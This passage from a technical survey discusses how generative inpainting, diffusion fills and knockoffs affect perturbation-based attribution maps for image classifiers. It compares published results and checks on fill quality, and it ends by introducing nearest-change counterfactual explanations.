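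To keep the maps smooth, FIDO learns θ on a grid of 56 by 56, interpolates it to the full image, and adds a small penalty for differences between neighbouring values. Chang and colleagues ran 300 batches per image, which took about a minute on one graphics processor. Batches of fewer than four masks gave poor maps because the gradient estimates were too noisy. Four random seeds gave similar maps in the published examples. The search requires the classifier's gradients, so it can't explain a model available only through a company's interface.

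Chang and colleagues preferred the preservation question because the deletion maps had more artefacts, especially with an average-colour fill. They suspect that deletion is too easy because an input can lose its class by moving towards any of the 999 others. The search can therefore find small, meaningless changes that fool the classifier. Such changes are less likely to raise the probability of one particular class.

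### Six fills in the same search

FIDO works with any fill, so Chang and colleagues could keep the search the same and change only the replacement values. They used the preservation question, a ResNet and the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The last two rows of the table are for comparison. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Map | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
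| FIDO, average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| FIDO, blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO, random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| FIDO, average of nearby kept pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| FIDO, variational autoencoder (VAE) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| FIDO, GAN inpainter | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Centred box, half the image | 46.9% | 0.414 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's mask network | 47.8% | 0.076 |

The VAE and the GAN (generative adversarial network) are both trained image generators. Chang and colleagues also count the average of nearby kept pixels as generative, because it depends on what is kept, but it requires no training.

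The GAN fill has by far the best saliency metric. With the metric's logarithms undone, the typical ratio of crop area to class probability is 2.3 for the average-colour fill and about 1.0 for the GAN, so the GAN's maps picked out much smaller crops for the same confidence. None of the other five fills, including the VAE, beat the centred box, which uses no explanation. The result therefore supports this particular inpainter more than generative fills in general. Dabkowski and Gal's network came fairly close to the GAN after training with simple fills, so a good fill is not the only way to get a compact map.

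On localisation the GAN has the worst error rate of the six, 57.0 per cent, which is barely better than guessing the whole image (59.7 per cent). Chang and colleagues expected some of this, since compact maps rarely fill a human-drawn box. Their cut-off, which counted every pixel with θ above 0.5 as salient, probably matters too. When Agarwal and Nguyen ran the same code on 2,000 photographs and chose the cut-off using a separate set of images, FIDO with the GAN failed on 27.9 per cent, well below the whole-image guess of about 39 per cent. So the 57.0 per cent is weak evidence that the maps are in the wrong place.

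### Whether the search or the fill deserves the credit

FIDO changed both the search and the fill. To separate their effects, Chang and colleagues tested the older search by Fong and Vedaldi with the GAN fill, and FIDO with simple fills, on 1,000 photographs. The older search adjusts a single mask with continuous values between 0 and 1. The table gives the saliency metric.

| Search | Blur | Random colours | GAN inpainter |
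|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's | 1.097 | 0.912 | 0.535 |
| FIDO | 0.763 | 0.784 | −0.092 |

Replacing blur with the GAN improved the older search's results by 0.56 and FIDO's by 0.86. Switching from the older search to FIDO improved results by 0.33 with blur and by 0.63 with the GAN. Each change helped more when combined with the other.

The reason seems to be the fractional mask. An inpainter needs each pixel marked as either missing or present, and a mask value of 0.4 doesn't specify which. Chang and colleagues therefore had to pick a threshold and treat everything on one side of it as removed before calling the GAN. The 0.535 is the best result from eight thresholds. The others ranged from 0.595 to 1.426, and some were worse than blur. FIDO draws binary masks, so it needs no threshold.

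The older search may be slightly better than it looks in the table. Chang and colleagues found that it needed a per-pixel penalty roughly five times FIDO's to produce comparable maps, so some of its deficit could come from tuning. But Agarwal and Nguyen found, in preliminary experiments whose data they don't show, that adding an inpainter to the original optimisation did not make the maps more accurate.

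### Inpainting inside three older methods

Agarwal and Nguyen asked whether an inpainter would improve existing methods. They chose three of these methods and paired a ResNet-50 with DeepFill-v1, the GAN inpainter that Chang and colleagues had used.

For the sliding patch, inpainted content replaced the grey square at every position, and nothing else changed. The modified version of LIME likewise used the inpainter to fill each random set of hidden pieces. Both methods need only the classifier's outputs.

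Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbation took more work to adapt. The original method searches for a fractional mask that lowers the class probability when the masked area is blurred, and it uses several penalties to keep the mask small and smooth. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced this with a simpler search called MP2, which starts with nothing removed, adds the two mask cells with the largest gradients at each step, and stops when the class probability reaches chance (0.001 on ImageNet). MP2 has four fewer settings to tune. They then made a second version that fills the removed area with inpainted content instead of blur.

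These are the results for 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with lower values better throughout.

| Method | Fill | Localisation error | Deletion | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | grey | 41.9% | 0.200 | 0.377 |
| Sliding patch | inpainted | 38.95% | 0.177 | 0.312 |
| LIME | grey | 28.05% | 0.136 | 0.119 |
| LIME | inpainted | 26.55% | 0.117 | 0.116 |
| Meaningful perturbation | blur | 29.35% | 0.165 | 0.118 |
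| MP2 | blur | 24.4% | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| MP2 | inpainted | 24.03% | 0.131 | 0.054 |
| FIDO | inpainted | 27.9% | 0.164 | 0.107 |
| Random map | none | – | 0.208 | 0.329 |

Inpainting improved every method on every measure, but some of the gains are tiny. MP2's localisation error fell by 0.37 percentage points, or about seven photographs in 2,000. Nearly all of the improvement over the original meaningful perturbation came from the simpler search, which still used blur. LIME's saliency metric changed by only 0.003. Agarwal and Nguyen describe the two versions of LIME as on a par, and suggest that its pieces are so coarse that both versions tend to highlight the same ones.

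The sliding patch gained more from inpainting, but it had done poorly with grey, scoring worse than a random map on the saliency metric. With inpainting, its localisation error was 38.95 per cent. The paper gives the error of guessing the whole image as 38.56 per cent in one place and 39.7 per cent in another, so it is unclear whether the improved method beats that guess.

The deletion results are the most convincing. The score, where lower is better, fell by between 11 and 14 per cent for each method, and it also fell on Places365, a dataset of scenes with its own classifier and inpainter. The test blanked out pixels with grey, which should have favoured the maps made with grey if it favoured any. Inpainted LIME did better than inpainted MP2 on both datasets (0.117 against 0.131 on ImageNet, and 0.158 against 0.187 on Places365), although Agarwal and Nguyen write that inpainted MP2 outperformed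 all the other methods on this measure.

They attribute MP2's lead over FIDO to its use of deletion rather than preservation. FIDO's preservation search makes the inpainter invent a whole background around a small kept region, a task it wasn't trained for, while deletion requires it to continue the background across the object. This explanation is plausible, although Chang and colleagues preferred preservation. But the methods also differ in their search, mask resolution and penalties, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing deletion over preservation. Scoring FIDO with each of its two losses would isolate it.

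### Stability, and a retest in 2026

Agarwal and Nguyen also tested whether inpainting made explanations more consistent. On 1,000 photographs, they varied the patch size for the sliding patch, the mask size for MP2, and the random batch of 500 hidden combinations for LIME. Only the LIME test measured the effect of the random seed. They reported that the inpainted versions were more consistent, except that the two sliding-patch versions tied on rank correlation. LIME's advantage from inpainting was about three times as large when the photograph was divided into 150 pieces as when it was divided into 50. But on images of birds and medium-sized objects, LIME was often more consistent with grey filling than with inpainting.

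Lindl and colleagues repeated the LIME comparison in 2026 and got the opposite result. They made ten explanations for each of 100 ImageNet photographs and measured how well the rankings of the top ten pieces agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested LaMa, a newer inpainter designed for large holes, and measured realism with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the features of filled images with those of real ones.

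| Fill in LIME | FID (lower is more realistic) | Agreement between runs | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour of each piece | 30.5 | 0.889 | −1.625 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 | 0.723 | −1.637 |
| LaMa | 6.7 | 0.852 | −1.766 |

Ordinary LIME was the most stable, and DeepFill was by far the least stable. DeepFill's pictures were also further from real photographs than those with flat patches of colour.

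Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the simple fill. Agarwal and Nguyen used one grey for every hidden piece, which produced the jigsaw puzzles and mazes described earlier. Lindl and colleagues filled each piece with its own average colour, which leaves a coarse mosaic of the original photograph. The mosaic is easier for the classifier to handle, but it removes less of the original. The two groups also used different classifiers, numbers of samples, measures of agreement and implementations of DeepFill. We therefore can't conclude that inpainting makes LIME more stable in general.

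Lindl and colleagues offer two explanations for why inpainted versions are unstable. The first is that an inpainter fills a hidden piece differently depending on what else is hidden, whereas a fixed colour makes it look the same in every sample. This dependence can be useful, since an object made of two pieces disappears only when both are hidden, but it adds variation. The second is that the holes are enlarged, which makes neighbouring pieces overlap.

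They enlarged the holes because automatic segmentation often leaves a thin rim of the object outside the mask. In a photograph of rose hips, LaMa used the rim to paint the rose hips back, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. Enlarging the hole by eight pixels on each side made the rose hips disappear, and the confidence dropped sharply. But more enlargement isn't always better. For LaMa, enlarging by three pixels gave the best average saliency metric (−1.816), while eight pixels gave a worse average than no enlargement (−1.692).

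These differences in the saliency metric are all small. The gap between ordinary LIME and the best LaMa version was 0.19, on only 100 photographs, while scores for the middle half of the photographs spanned more than one unit for every method. The benefit is clearest in single cases. In one photograph of a sticking plaster, LIME failed to rank the plaster first with any of eight simple fills, including the average colours of the piece and of its neighbours, but succeeded with LaMa. An explanation took about 4 seconds with plain colours and 12 with LaMa, so trying both takes little time.

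### Diffusion inpainters

LaMa and DeepFill fill a hole in a single pass through a network. Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs for generating images, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) describes how RePaint uses a diffusion model to fill a hole. At every step, RePaint overwrites the kept region with the original pixels plus a matching amount of noise, so the network generates only the hidden part. To make the two parts fit together, it adds noise back and repeats the step, 20 times by default. The paper also uses the classifier to steer the fill towards another class, so the result is a counterfactual image rather than a neutral replacement.

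What a diffusion fill represents depends on the generator's training data. *IBO* uses RePaint with a model trained only on normal tissue, so its fills show what healthy tissue might look like in that spot. This suits a pathologist who asks whether the classifier responds to the tumour, but it does not give the conditional average over all slides, where the fill near a tumour would often be more tumour. *IBO* also warns that a fill can match the neighbouring texture and still not make sense in the image as a whole.

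Several studies since 2025 have used modern generators to find out which part of an image drives a prediction:

- *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* applied Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, to drone photographs of harbour seals. After it replaced the seals with ice or water, a seal detector found nothing in 36 of 44 photographs. When the seals stayed and the background changed, detections disappeared in only 6.4 per cent of 660 composites. The detector evidently relied on the animals and not on their surroundings.
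- *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* removed 1,306 objects from 307 scenes with the image generator Nano Banana 2 and measured how much each removal changed a model's description of the scene. Fourteen people checked the edits. The 19 models identified the object that mattered most to people in 57 to 65 per cent of scenes, while one group of people matched another in 73 per cent.
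- *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) looks for backdoor triggers, patterns that an attacker has trained a classifier to obey. It fills one region at a time with Stable Diffusion and checks whether the prediction changes. For low-resolution images it uses a cheaper fill, because diffusion adds computation there and little useful context.

Diffusion models can also fill in tabular data. Lindl and colleagues cite work by Tritscher and others (2024) that used one to supply replacement values when computing Shapley values. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to score explanation maps from other methods.

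These studies extend generative fills to detectors, language output and security, but they don't overturn the earlier findings because they address different questions. No published study seems to have put a diffusion inpainter into FIDO, LIME or MP2 and compared the maps with those from grey, blur and GAN fills. The direct evidence on how much a generative fill improves an attribution map therefore still dates from 2018 to 2020, with the LaMa retest of 2026 as the main update.

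Computing time is one reason for the gap. Lindl and colleagues ruled out diffusion because LIME typically needs 1,000 filled images per explanation. The seal study cites a 2022 figure of five days on one A100 graphics processor for 50,000 images, or 8.6 seconds each. At that rate, one LIME explanation would take about two hours and twenty-four minutes. Faster diffusion models now exist and, according to the seal study, should cut the time by orders of magnitude. Checking a few large regions, as in the three studies listed, is already practical.

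### One fill or an average of many

The conditional definition of removal requires an average over plausible fills, yet most of these methods use one fill per mask. One fill is enough if the classifier's output varies little between fills. For example, if the hidden region is a patch of clear sky, every plausible fill is more sky. But if the region is an animal's head, the classifier might give a probability of 0.9 for one fill and 0.1 for another. The average would then be near 0.5, and the result from either fill alone would be far from it.

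With m independent fills, the typical error of the average is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by √m. If that standard deviation is 0.2, one fill is too few to detect an effect of 0.04 reliably, and even 25 fills leave an error as large as the effect. Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant change beyond ten samples, but their fills only continued the colours around a small patch. A diffusion model that generates whole objects could need many more samples.

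Some methods average over many fills without drawing several for the same mask. LIME fits its weights to hundreds of filled images, and FIDO's search runs through 300 batches of masks, so any single fill has little influence. With a sliding patch, each value in the map comes from one filled image, so an unusual fill can distort that value. Similarly, one fill per photograph is enough to estimate an average over 1,000 photographs, but not to explain any one of them. Averaging does not remove an error that the generator makes every time.

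Averaging also isn't possible with every generator. DeepFill takes only a photograph and a mask as input, so running it twice gives the same picture. VAEs can produce varied fills, but Chang and colleagues got better results from the VAE's single average prediction than from random draws. An average picture can't replace an average of the classifier's outputs over several pictures. If the hidden animal is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, the average picture is a blur that resembles neither, and the classifier may respond to it differently than it would to either animal.

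The order of averaging and converting to log-odds also matters. Zintgraf and colleagues average the probabilities, then convert the result. FIDO's loss averages the log-odds directly, although Chang and colleagues define a missing region by its average probability. Suppose two fills give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001. The average probability is 0.25, but the average log-odds is −3.45, which corresponds to a probability of 0.03. Generators do produce strange fills, and a single one can dominate an average of log-odds.

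Replacing seals with boats in the seal study produced this variation. With two similar-looking boats, the detector found nothing in one case and a seal, with a confidence of 0.45, in the other. The investigators had fixed the random seed so that others could reproduce the images, but they would have needed to try more seeds to learn how often the detector mistakes a boat in that position for a seal.

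## How generative fills mislead

Averaging over several fills can't remove two opposite kinds of error. Some fills are so unlike real data that the classifier reacts to the fill itself, which causes false positive attributions. Others are so close to the original that the prediction hardly changes, which causes false negatives. The false negatives are harder to notice because the filled images look realistic.

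### Feathers in the background

In a preservation search, DeepFill has to create a background, but it was trained only to extend an existing one. Agarwal and Nguyen compared the two tasks on 50 bird photographs, using a segmentation network to outline each bird. When DeepFill filled in the outlined area, it replaced the bird with realistic background. When it filled in everything except the bird, the new backgrounds contained bird parts such as feathers and beaks.

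DeepFill fills a hole partly by copying texture from the visible part of the image, so when only a bird is visible, it can copy only the bird's texture.

These fragments could lower the classifier's score, because the picture is strange, or raise it, because feathers are evidence of a bird. A higher score is a bigger problem in a preservation search, which looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high. Copied feathers help keep it high, so a region can seem sufficient when part of the evidence comes from the inpainter. Agarwal and Nguyen judged these pictures by eye, so we don't know how large the effect was. The effect can't directly explain FIDO's good result on the saliency metric, which uses no fill.

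A recognisable piece of the kept object in the fill is a warning sign. A simple check is to crop out part of the generated background and classify it separately. If the classifier still labels the crop as a bird, the fill is contributing to the score.

The obvious remedy is to hide less of the image. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, which used a 2026 image generator, discarded any mask that covered more than 30 per cent of the picture, because removing large structures can make a generator invent content. It also never removed sky, walls or ground. These precautions don't show how badly the generator would have done without them. But a preservation search usually hides far more than 30 per cent of the image. Nobody seems to have repeated the bird comparison with a diffusion model.

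### Deletion or preservation

Agarwal and Nguyen concluded that inpainters suit the deletion question better. Chang and colleagues had earlier used the same inpainter and preferred preservation because their deletion maps contained more artefacts. The two findings concern different things, so they do not necessarily conflict.

Agarwal and Nguyen looked at filled images with masks chosen by a segmentation network, while Chang and colleagues looked at saliency maps with masks chosen by a search. An inpainter can do well on a mask that covers a whole bird, but a deletion search can instead choose scattered pixels whose replacement happens to confuse the classifier. Such pixels are easiest to find when the fill is crude.

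A preservation search can likewise produce a tidy map from poor fills. At the start, FIDO keeps each pixel with probability 0.5, so the inpainter has visible pixels all around each gap. As the search narrows to a small region, the inpainter has to invent more of the image, such as the background around a bird. The fills probably get worse towards the end of the search, when the map is taking its final form.

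The two papers disagree about whether background texture is easier for a generator to produce. Chang and colleagues suggest that it may be, and offer this as a possible reason for preferring preservation. The results for the 50 birds are evidence against this, at least for DeepFill when it is given only the bird.

Chang and colleagues' warning about deletion matters more for a grey or blurred fill. For an inpainter that only continues backgrounds, deletion is the safer choice, provided that somebody checks that the search removed a recognisable part of the image and not scattered pixels. As the photograph of seals showed, the part whose removal changes the classification can differ from the part that is sufficient for it, so a deletion map can't identify the sufficient part. Finding that part requires a generator that can fill large holes.

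### Realistic fills that restore the evidence

A fill can look natural and still defeat the purpose of removal, as when the inpainter completed the freight car or painted the rose hips back. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) explains that only a perfect inpainter can completely hide the mask's shape, which may reveal the class, but that its fill then adds extra information about the class. Rong and colleagues wanted filled pixels that are hard to tell from original ones, and getting them involves this trade-off.

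To remove an object, the mask should cover all of it. The scene-description study merged the masks of objects with the same label that lay less than 30 pixels apart, so that a group of candles disappeared together. It then enlarged each mask before filling it, and excluded images in which part of the object remained.

When the hidden region is part of an object, a generative fill can be correct to redraw that part. Suppose we hide a bird's beak and leave its head visible. Nearly every real photograph with such a head also has a beak, so a conditional fill should draw one. If the classifier's score doesn't change, that shows only that the classifier doesn't need the original beak pixels when another beak replaces them, and it may still rely on there being a beak.

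### Generators trained on other data

Another problem arises when the generator and the classifier were trained on different data. Agarwal and Nguyen paired each classifier with an inpainter trained on the same dataset, either ImageNet or Places365. Recent studies more often use an off-the-shelf, general-purpose generator. For example, *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses a Stable Diffusion inpainter that Runway ML trained.

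Suppose a classifier has seen polar bears only on snow, and a generator trained on a wider collection of images puts a concrete zoo enclosure behind one. The picture would look realistic to people but be off-distribution for the classifier. Looking at the fills won't reveal this. The distance measure described earlier is more useful because it relies on the classifier's own features.

Using the same training data has a drawback too. A generator whose training images also show polar bears only on snow will paint snow back around the bear. If the classifier detects polar bears by the snow, its score will stay high, and the explanation will treat the snow as unimportant. The zoo enclosure would have exposed the shortcut. An outside generator can therefore be better for finding shortcuts, but only if we can rule out that the score fell because the picture was unlike the classifier's training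 data.

### Pixels that are easy to predict

Popescu and colleagues argue that generative fills can be over-regularised. A good generator predicts many of the hidden pixels correctly, and replacing a pixel with nearly the same value can't change the score much. For small changes in a smooth model, the drop in the score is approximately

$$f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) \approx \sum_{i \in \bar S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)$$

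where the sum runs over the hidden pixels. Each term is the gradient, which measures how strongly the model responds to a pixel, multiplied by the difference between the original and the fill. If the difference is close to zero, so is the term, however large the gradient. A well-predicted pixel therefore gets little credit even if the model relies on it heavily.

Whether this is an error depends on how well the surroundings determine the pixel. For example, a pixel might be either on (1) or off (0), with a 0.7 probability of being on given its surroundings. In the image being explained, it is on. The model outputs 1 if the pixel's value exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With the pixel hidden, the model's average output given the surroundings is 0.7, so the correct expected drop is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

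A generator that returns one best guess gives a different answer. If it returns the mean, 0.7, the model still outputs 1 because 0.7 exceeds 0.5, so the drop is 0. If it returns the most likely value, 1, the drop is also 0. The table also shows a linear model, whose output is the pixel's value.

| Fill | Drop, threshold model | Drop, linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many random draws | 0.3 | 0.3 |
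| Mean value (0.7) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Likeliest value (1) | 0 | 0 |

The mean fill is correct for the linear model but not for the threshold model, and image classifiers are far from linear. It can also exaggerate the change. If the pixel had been off, the model's output would have been 0 and the correct change −0.7, but a mean fill would have given −1.

Hiding more pixels can make the error larger. Suppose the model outputs 1 only if ten such pixels are all on, and each is on with probability 0.7 independently of the others. Random draws would turn them all on only 2.8 per cent of the time (0.7 to the tenth power), so the correct drop is 0.97. Filling each pixel with its most likely value turns them all on, so the measured drop is still 0.

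DeepFill and the VAE from Chang and colleagues each return a single fill, so they can make this error. A generator that samples at random can also make it if its samples vary too little. For example, if it turned the pixel on 95 per cent of the time, the average drop would be 0.05 no matter how many samples we took.

A pixel that is redundant with its surroundings produces the same small drop. If the pixel were on with probability 0.999 given its surroundings, the correct drop would be 0.001, and an attribution near zero would correctly answer the conditional question. That attribution would not show whether the model reads the pixel, as with duplicated columns in tabular data. A better generator would not help, because it would also give a drop of 0.001.

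### What a knockoff is

Popescu and colleagues proposed knockoffs as a remedy. Barber and Candès introduced knockoffs in 2015 to find out which variables in a dataset help predict an outcome. Each variable gets an artificial partner that resembles it statistically but adds nothing to the prediction. If a regression gives the partner as much weight as the original, the original probably isn't predictive.

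A knockoff X̃ of the features X has to satisfy two conditions. The first is *exchangeability*: for any set of features S, swapping those features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged,

$$(X, \tilde{X})_{\mathrm{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde{X})$$

The other condition is that the knockoff X̃ gives no information about the outcome Y beyond what X gives, written X̃ ⊥ Y | X. This holds if we construct the knockoff without using Y. A perfect copy of X would meet both conditions, so we also make each knockoff as weakly correlated with its original as possible.

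Exchangeability is attractive for in-filling because it implies that an image with some pixels swapped for their knockoffs has the same distribution as real images, as long as we choose the pixels without looking at the image or its knockoff. FIDO searches for the mask that changes the score most favourably, so images filled in using its masks aren't guaranteed to have that distribution, even if the knockoffs are exact.

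The correlation can't always be made low, either. Take two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and suppose each knockoff has correlation c with its own original. Exchangeability makes the correlation between X₁ and X̃₂ equal to ρ, like that between X₁ and X₂. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_1 + \tilde{X}_1 - X_2 - \tilde{X}_2) = 4 + 4c - 8\rho$$

A variance can't be negative, so c is at least 2ρ − 1. If ρ is 0.9, each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original. A random draw from the conditional distribution would have a correlation of ρ² = 0.81 (for normally distributed features), so knockoffs offer almost no improvement. At ρ = 0.5, the lowest possible correlation is 0, compared with 0.25 for the conditional draw. Knockoffs can therefore help with moderately predictable features, but not much with nearly identical neighbouring pixels.

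### Knockoffs on handwritten digits

Popescu and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 on MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of handwritten digits. They used a VAE to make each knockoff one pixel at a time. They set a pixel to zero, passed the image through the VAE, kept the VAE's value for that pixel, and moved on to the next pixel with the updated image. The VAE compressed each picture into five numbers. A version that used 16 overfitted and gave a worse balance between changing the image and keeping it recognisable to the classifier.

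They then ran FIDO with three fills on 2,966 digits that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly. "Flip" sets hidden pixels to the background value, "VAE" is an ordinary generative fill, and "knockoff" takes the pixels from the knockoff image. The table gives the saliency metric for the preservation question (lower is better). The cut-off is the value above which a pixel counts as salient.

| Cut-off | Flip | VAE | Knockoff |
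|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.266 | −0.440 | about −0.42 |
| 0.5 | −0.228 | −0.334 | −0.391 |
| 0.6 | −0.154 | −0.167 | −0.363 |

Knockoffs do better than the VAE at cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.4. Knockoff maps change less as the cut-off varies, which is useful because there is no principled way to choose it.

The knockoffs' advantage over the VAE comes from only a few digits. They did consistently better on 0, 3 and 8. At a cut-off of 0.5 they also did better on 1, but the VAE did better on the other six digits. The largest gap was on the 3s, where the VAE scored 0.739 and the knockoffs −0.340 (lower is better). In a simple average over the other nine digits, the two are nearly level, at −0.383 for the VAE and −0.380 for the knockoffs.

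Popescu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the knockoffs looked. For a 0, 3 or 8, the knockoff was usually another of those three digits, and the strokes that differed lay inside the digit, so the salient region stayed compact. For other digits, the knockoff moved strokes outside the digit, and the region spread out.

The fill also failed when the knockoff was a typical example of the same digit. Replacing parts of a 3 with parts of another 3 doesn't show what distinguishes a 3 from an 8, and the map could then stretch along the whole digit. This happened more often with a classifier that distinguished only 5s from 6s, and its knockoff maps were noisier than its VAE maps.

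### Whether the digits reveal false negatives

Popescu and colleagues conclude that over-regularised fills increase false negatives. Their results are consistent with this but do not establish it, because nobody knows which pixels the classifier used. When a knockoff map highlights more pixels than a VAE map, the extra pixels could be evidence the VAE missed or artefacts the knockoff added.

The 3s provide the best evidence that the VAE's regions left out pixels the classifier needed. Only a low class probability can push the saliency metric above zero, so an average of 0.739 means the classifier typically gave the correct class a probability below 0.48 when it saw only the enlarged crop. At a cut-off of 0.4 the average falls to 0.072, so some of the missing pixels had received credit just below the original cut-off.

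Another sign is that the VAE rarely changed background pixels. Suppose a dataset contains only 3s and 8s in equal numbers, and we hide the left side of a 3. The right side fits either digit, so a good conditional fill should close the loops about half the time. A fill that nearly always leaves the area blank makes the same error as the likeliest-value fill in the pixel example. Popescu and colleagues don't count how often their VAE closed the loops, which would have been a more direct test than the saliency metric.

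The VAE was also trained on an easier task, filling squares of 7 by 7 pixels (about 6 per cent of a digit image), whereas a preservation search hides most of the image. Its poor results on some digits may therefore be due to unfamiliar masks rather than over-regularisation.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because Popescu and colleagues used one knockoff image per digit throughout the search, whereas the VAE redrew its fill in every round. A fixed image gives the search a steadier target, and they suggest that this is why the knockoff maps looked similar for deletion and preservation. To separate the effect of the type of fill from the effect of redrawing it, one would have to run the search with a fixed VAE fill or with a new knockoff in every round.

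Knockoff maps may be more useful for the narrower task of explaining a prediction relative to one alternative, much as a chosen baseline does. For example, replacing parts of a 3 with parts of an 8 shows which pixels separate the two digits. But the generator determines the alternative, so the reader has to look at the knockoff to find out what it was.

### Knockoff methods on photographs

Popescu and colleagues left natural images for future work, and nobody seems to have published a test of knockoff fills on photographs since. The closest study is an earlier one, *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019), which combined an ordinary GAN inpainter with the statistical test from the knockoff method and applied it to an Inception-v3 classifier and 50 ImageNet photographs.

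The knockoff method usually tests the hypothesis that a feature adds no information about the outcome once we know the other features. Here the outcome is a neural network's output, and changing any pixel alters it at least slightly, so that hypothesis is always false. The researchers instead tested whether the score on the original is higher than one would expect from the fills.

For each patch, they subtracted the score with the patch filled from the original score to get a difference z. If the patch doesn't matter and the fill is good, the score is as likely to rise as to fall. The number of large rises therefore estimates how many unimportant patches are among the large falls. The method selects every patch with z above a threshold z*, the smallest for which

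$$\frac{1 + \#\{z \le -z^*\}}{\#\{z \ge z^*\}} \le 0.2$$

This aims to keep the share of false discoveries below 20 per cent. It selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches, so at most 13 can have shown a rise of that size.

A bad fill undermines this reasoning because it lowers the score even when the patch is unimportant. In a photograph of an airship, the classifier's probability for the correct class was 0.970. Filling the airship lowered it to 0.052, but filling an arbitrary piece of sky also lowered it, to 0.811, and the method selected both as important. The sky fill was visibly unrealistic. Burns and colleagues found that poor fills caused many of their counterintuitive selections. If poor fills make falls in the score outnumber rises, counting the large rises underestimates the number of false discoveries.

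### Checking a generator's fills

The airship example shows why it helps to look at the fills, especially those behind the largest or most surprising attributions. Burns and colleagues suggest automating part of this with a second network that rates how realistic each fill is and discards the bad ones. This network should not have access to the classifier's score, since discarding fills because their scores look wrong would bias the explanation towards what the investigator expected.

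An easy second check is to move the mask slightly. Burns and colleagues shifted automatically chosen boxes diagonally by one pixel and repeated the whole test. The resulting selections had an average pairwise overlap (intersection over union) of 0.749, so about one selected box in seven changed. An attribution that depends on a shift this small reflects the fill more than the classifier.

Drawing several fills for the same mask shows how much the score varies, and it corrects the error in the pixel example if the fills vary as much as real data. If the fills are nearly identical, either the surroundings determine the hidden part or the generator produces too little variety. Telling which requires comparing the fills with real values.

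Raj and Esha (2026), in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors*, show how to make one. A calorimeter is a grid of cells that measures the energy of particles, and some cells can be dead. They took 1,000 complete images, hid a block of 8 by 8 cells in each, and drew 50 fills for every gap. They then compared the true average energy T in the gap with the mean m and standard deviation σ of the 50 fills:

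$$z = \frac{T - m}{\sigma}$$

If the fills vary as much as they should, these z-scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over many images. A larger standard deviation means the fills are too alike. Raj and Esha tested four ways of drawing fills from the same diffusion network and found that the spread depended on the method. DDNM came closest to the ideal, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1.03, followed closely by RePaint, with 0.01 and 1.09. DDRM had a mean of −0.36 and a standard deviation of 1.24, so its fills were biased as well as too alike.

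They also counted how often the true energy fell inside the range that the fills predicted. A 90 per cent range should contain the true energy 90 per cent of the time. When the fill was a constant, the average of the visible cells, the range never contained the true energy at any level, because a single value has no range.

The diffusion network generated the "true" images in this study, so the test can detect a poor way of drawing fills but not a network that has learned the wrong distribution. Tests of generators used for explanations should use real images that were not in the training data.

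The classifier's output is also a better quantity to compare than brightness or energy, because it determines the attribution. If we choose masks without looking at the images and fill them with correct conditional draws, the filled images have the same distribution as the real ones, so the classifier should assign each class about as often after filling as before. In the pixel example, the model outputs 1 for 70 per cent of real inputs with those surroundings. Random draws preserve that share, but filling with the mean or the most likely value raises it to 100 per cent. The Kullback-Leibler measure of missingness bias can therefore detect over-regularised fills as well as grey squares.

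Putting the original values back would also pass that test, so a useful further check is to rank each real image's score among the scores of its fills. For a single image, we should expect the original to score above every fill if the hidden region is important. But over many images, with a class and masks chosen in advance, the original should rank near the top no more often than near the bottom.

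## Counterfactuals that rewrite the whole input

A lender might give a rejected loan applicant a whole-input counterfactual such as "Had your income been £50,000, we would have approved the loan." Many inputs would have reversed the decision, so the explanation depends on the rule for choosing among them.

### The nearest change of decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the input x′ closest to the original x for which the model f gives a chosen output y′:

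$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The computer solves for x′ at one value of λ, then raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the changes in all the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is how far a typical value lies from the median:

$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

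A change counts as small if the feature varies a lot between people. Adding up absolute changes favours altering only a few features.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by adding their income in thousands of pounds to three times their years in work, and approves scores of 65 or more. It ignores age. An applicant aged 23 earns £20,000 and has worked for five years, since she was 18, so her score is 35. The median absolute deviations are 10 for income, 5 for years in work and 8 for age.

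| Alternative | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years in work, still aged 23 | 65 | 10/5 = 2 |
| Income of £50,000 | 65 | 30/10 = 3 |
| 15 years in work, aged 33 | 65 | 10/5 + 10/8 = 3.25 |

The search returns the first row, a 23-year-old who started work at eight. Limiting each feature to the range in the data wouldn't prevent this, because plenty of people are 23 and plenty have worked for 15 years. Only the combination is impossible, as with the 80 kg four-year-old that a marginal fill produced.

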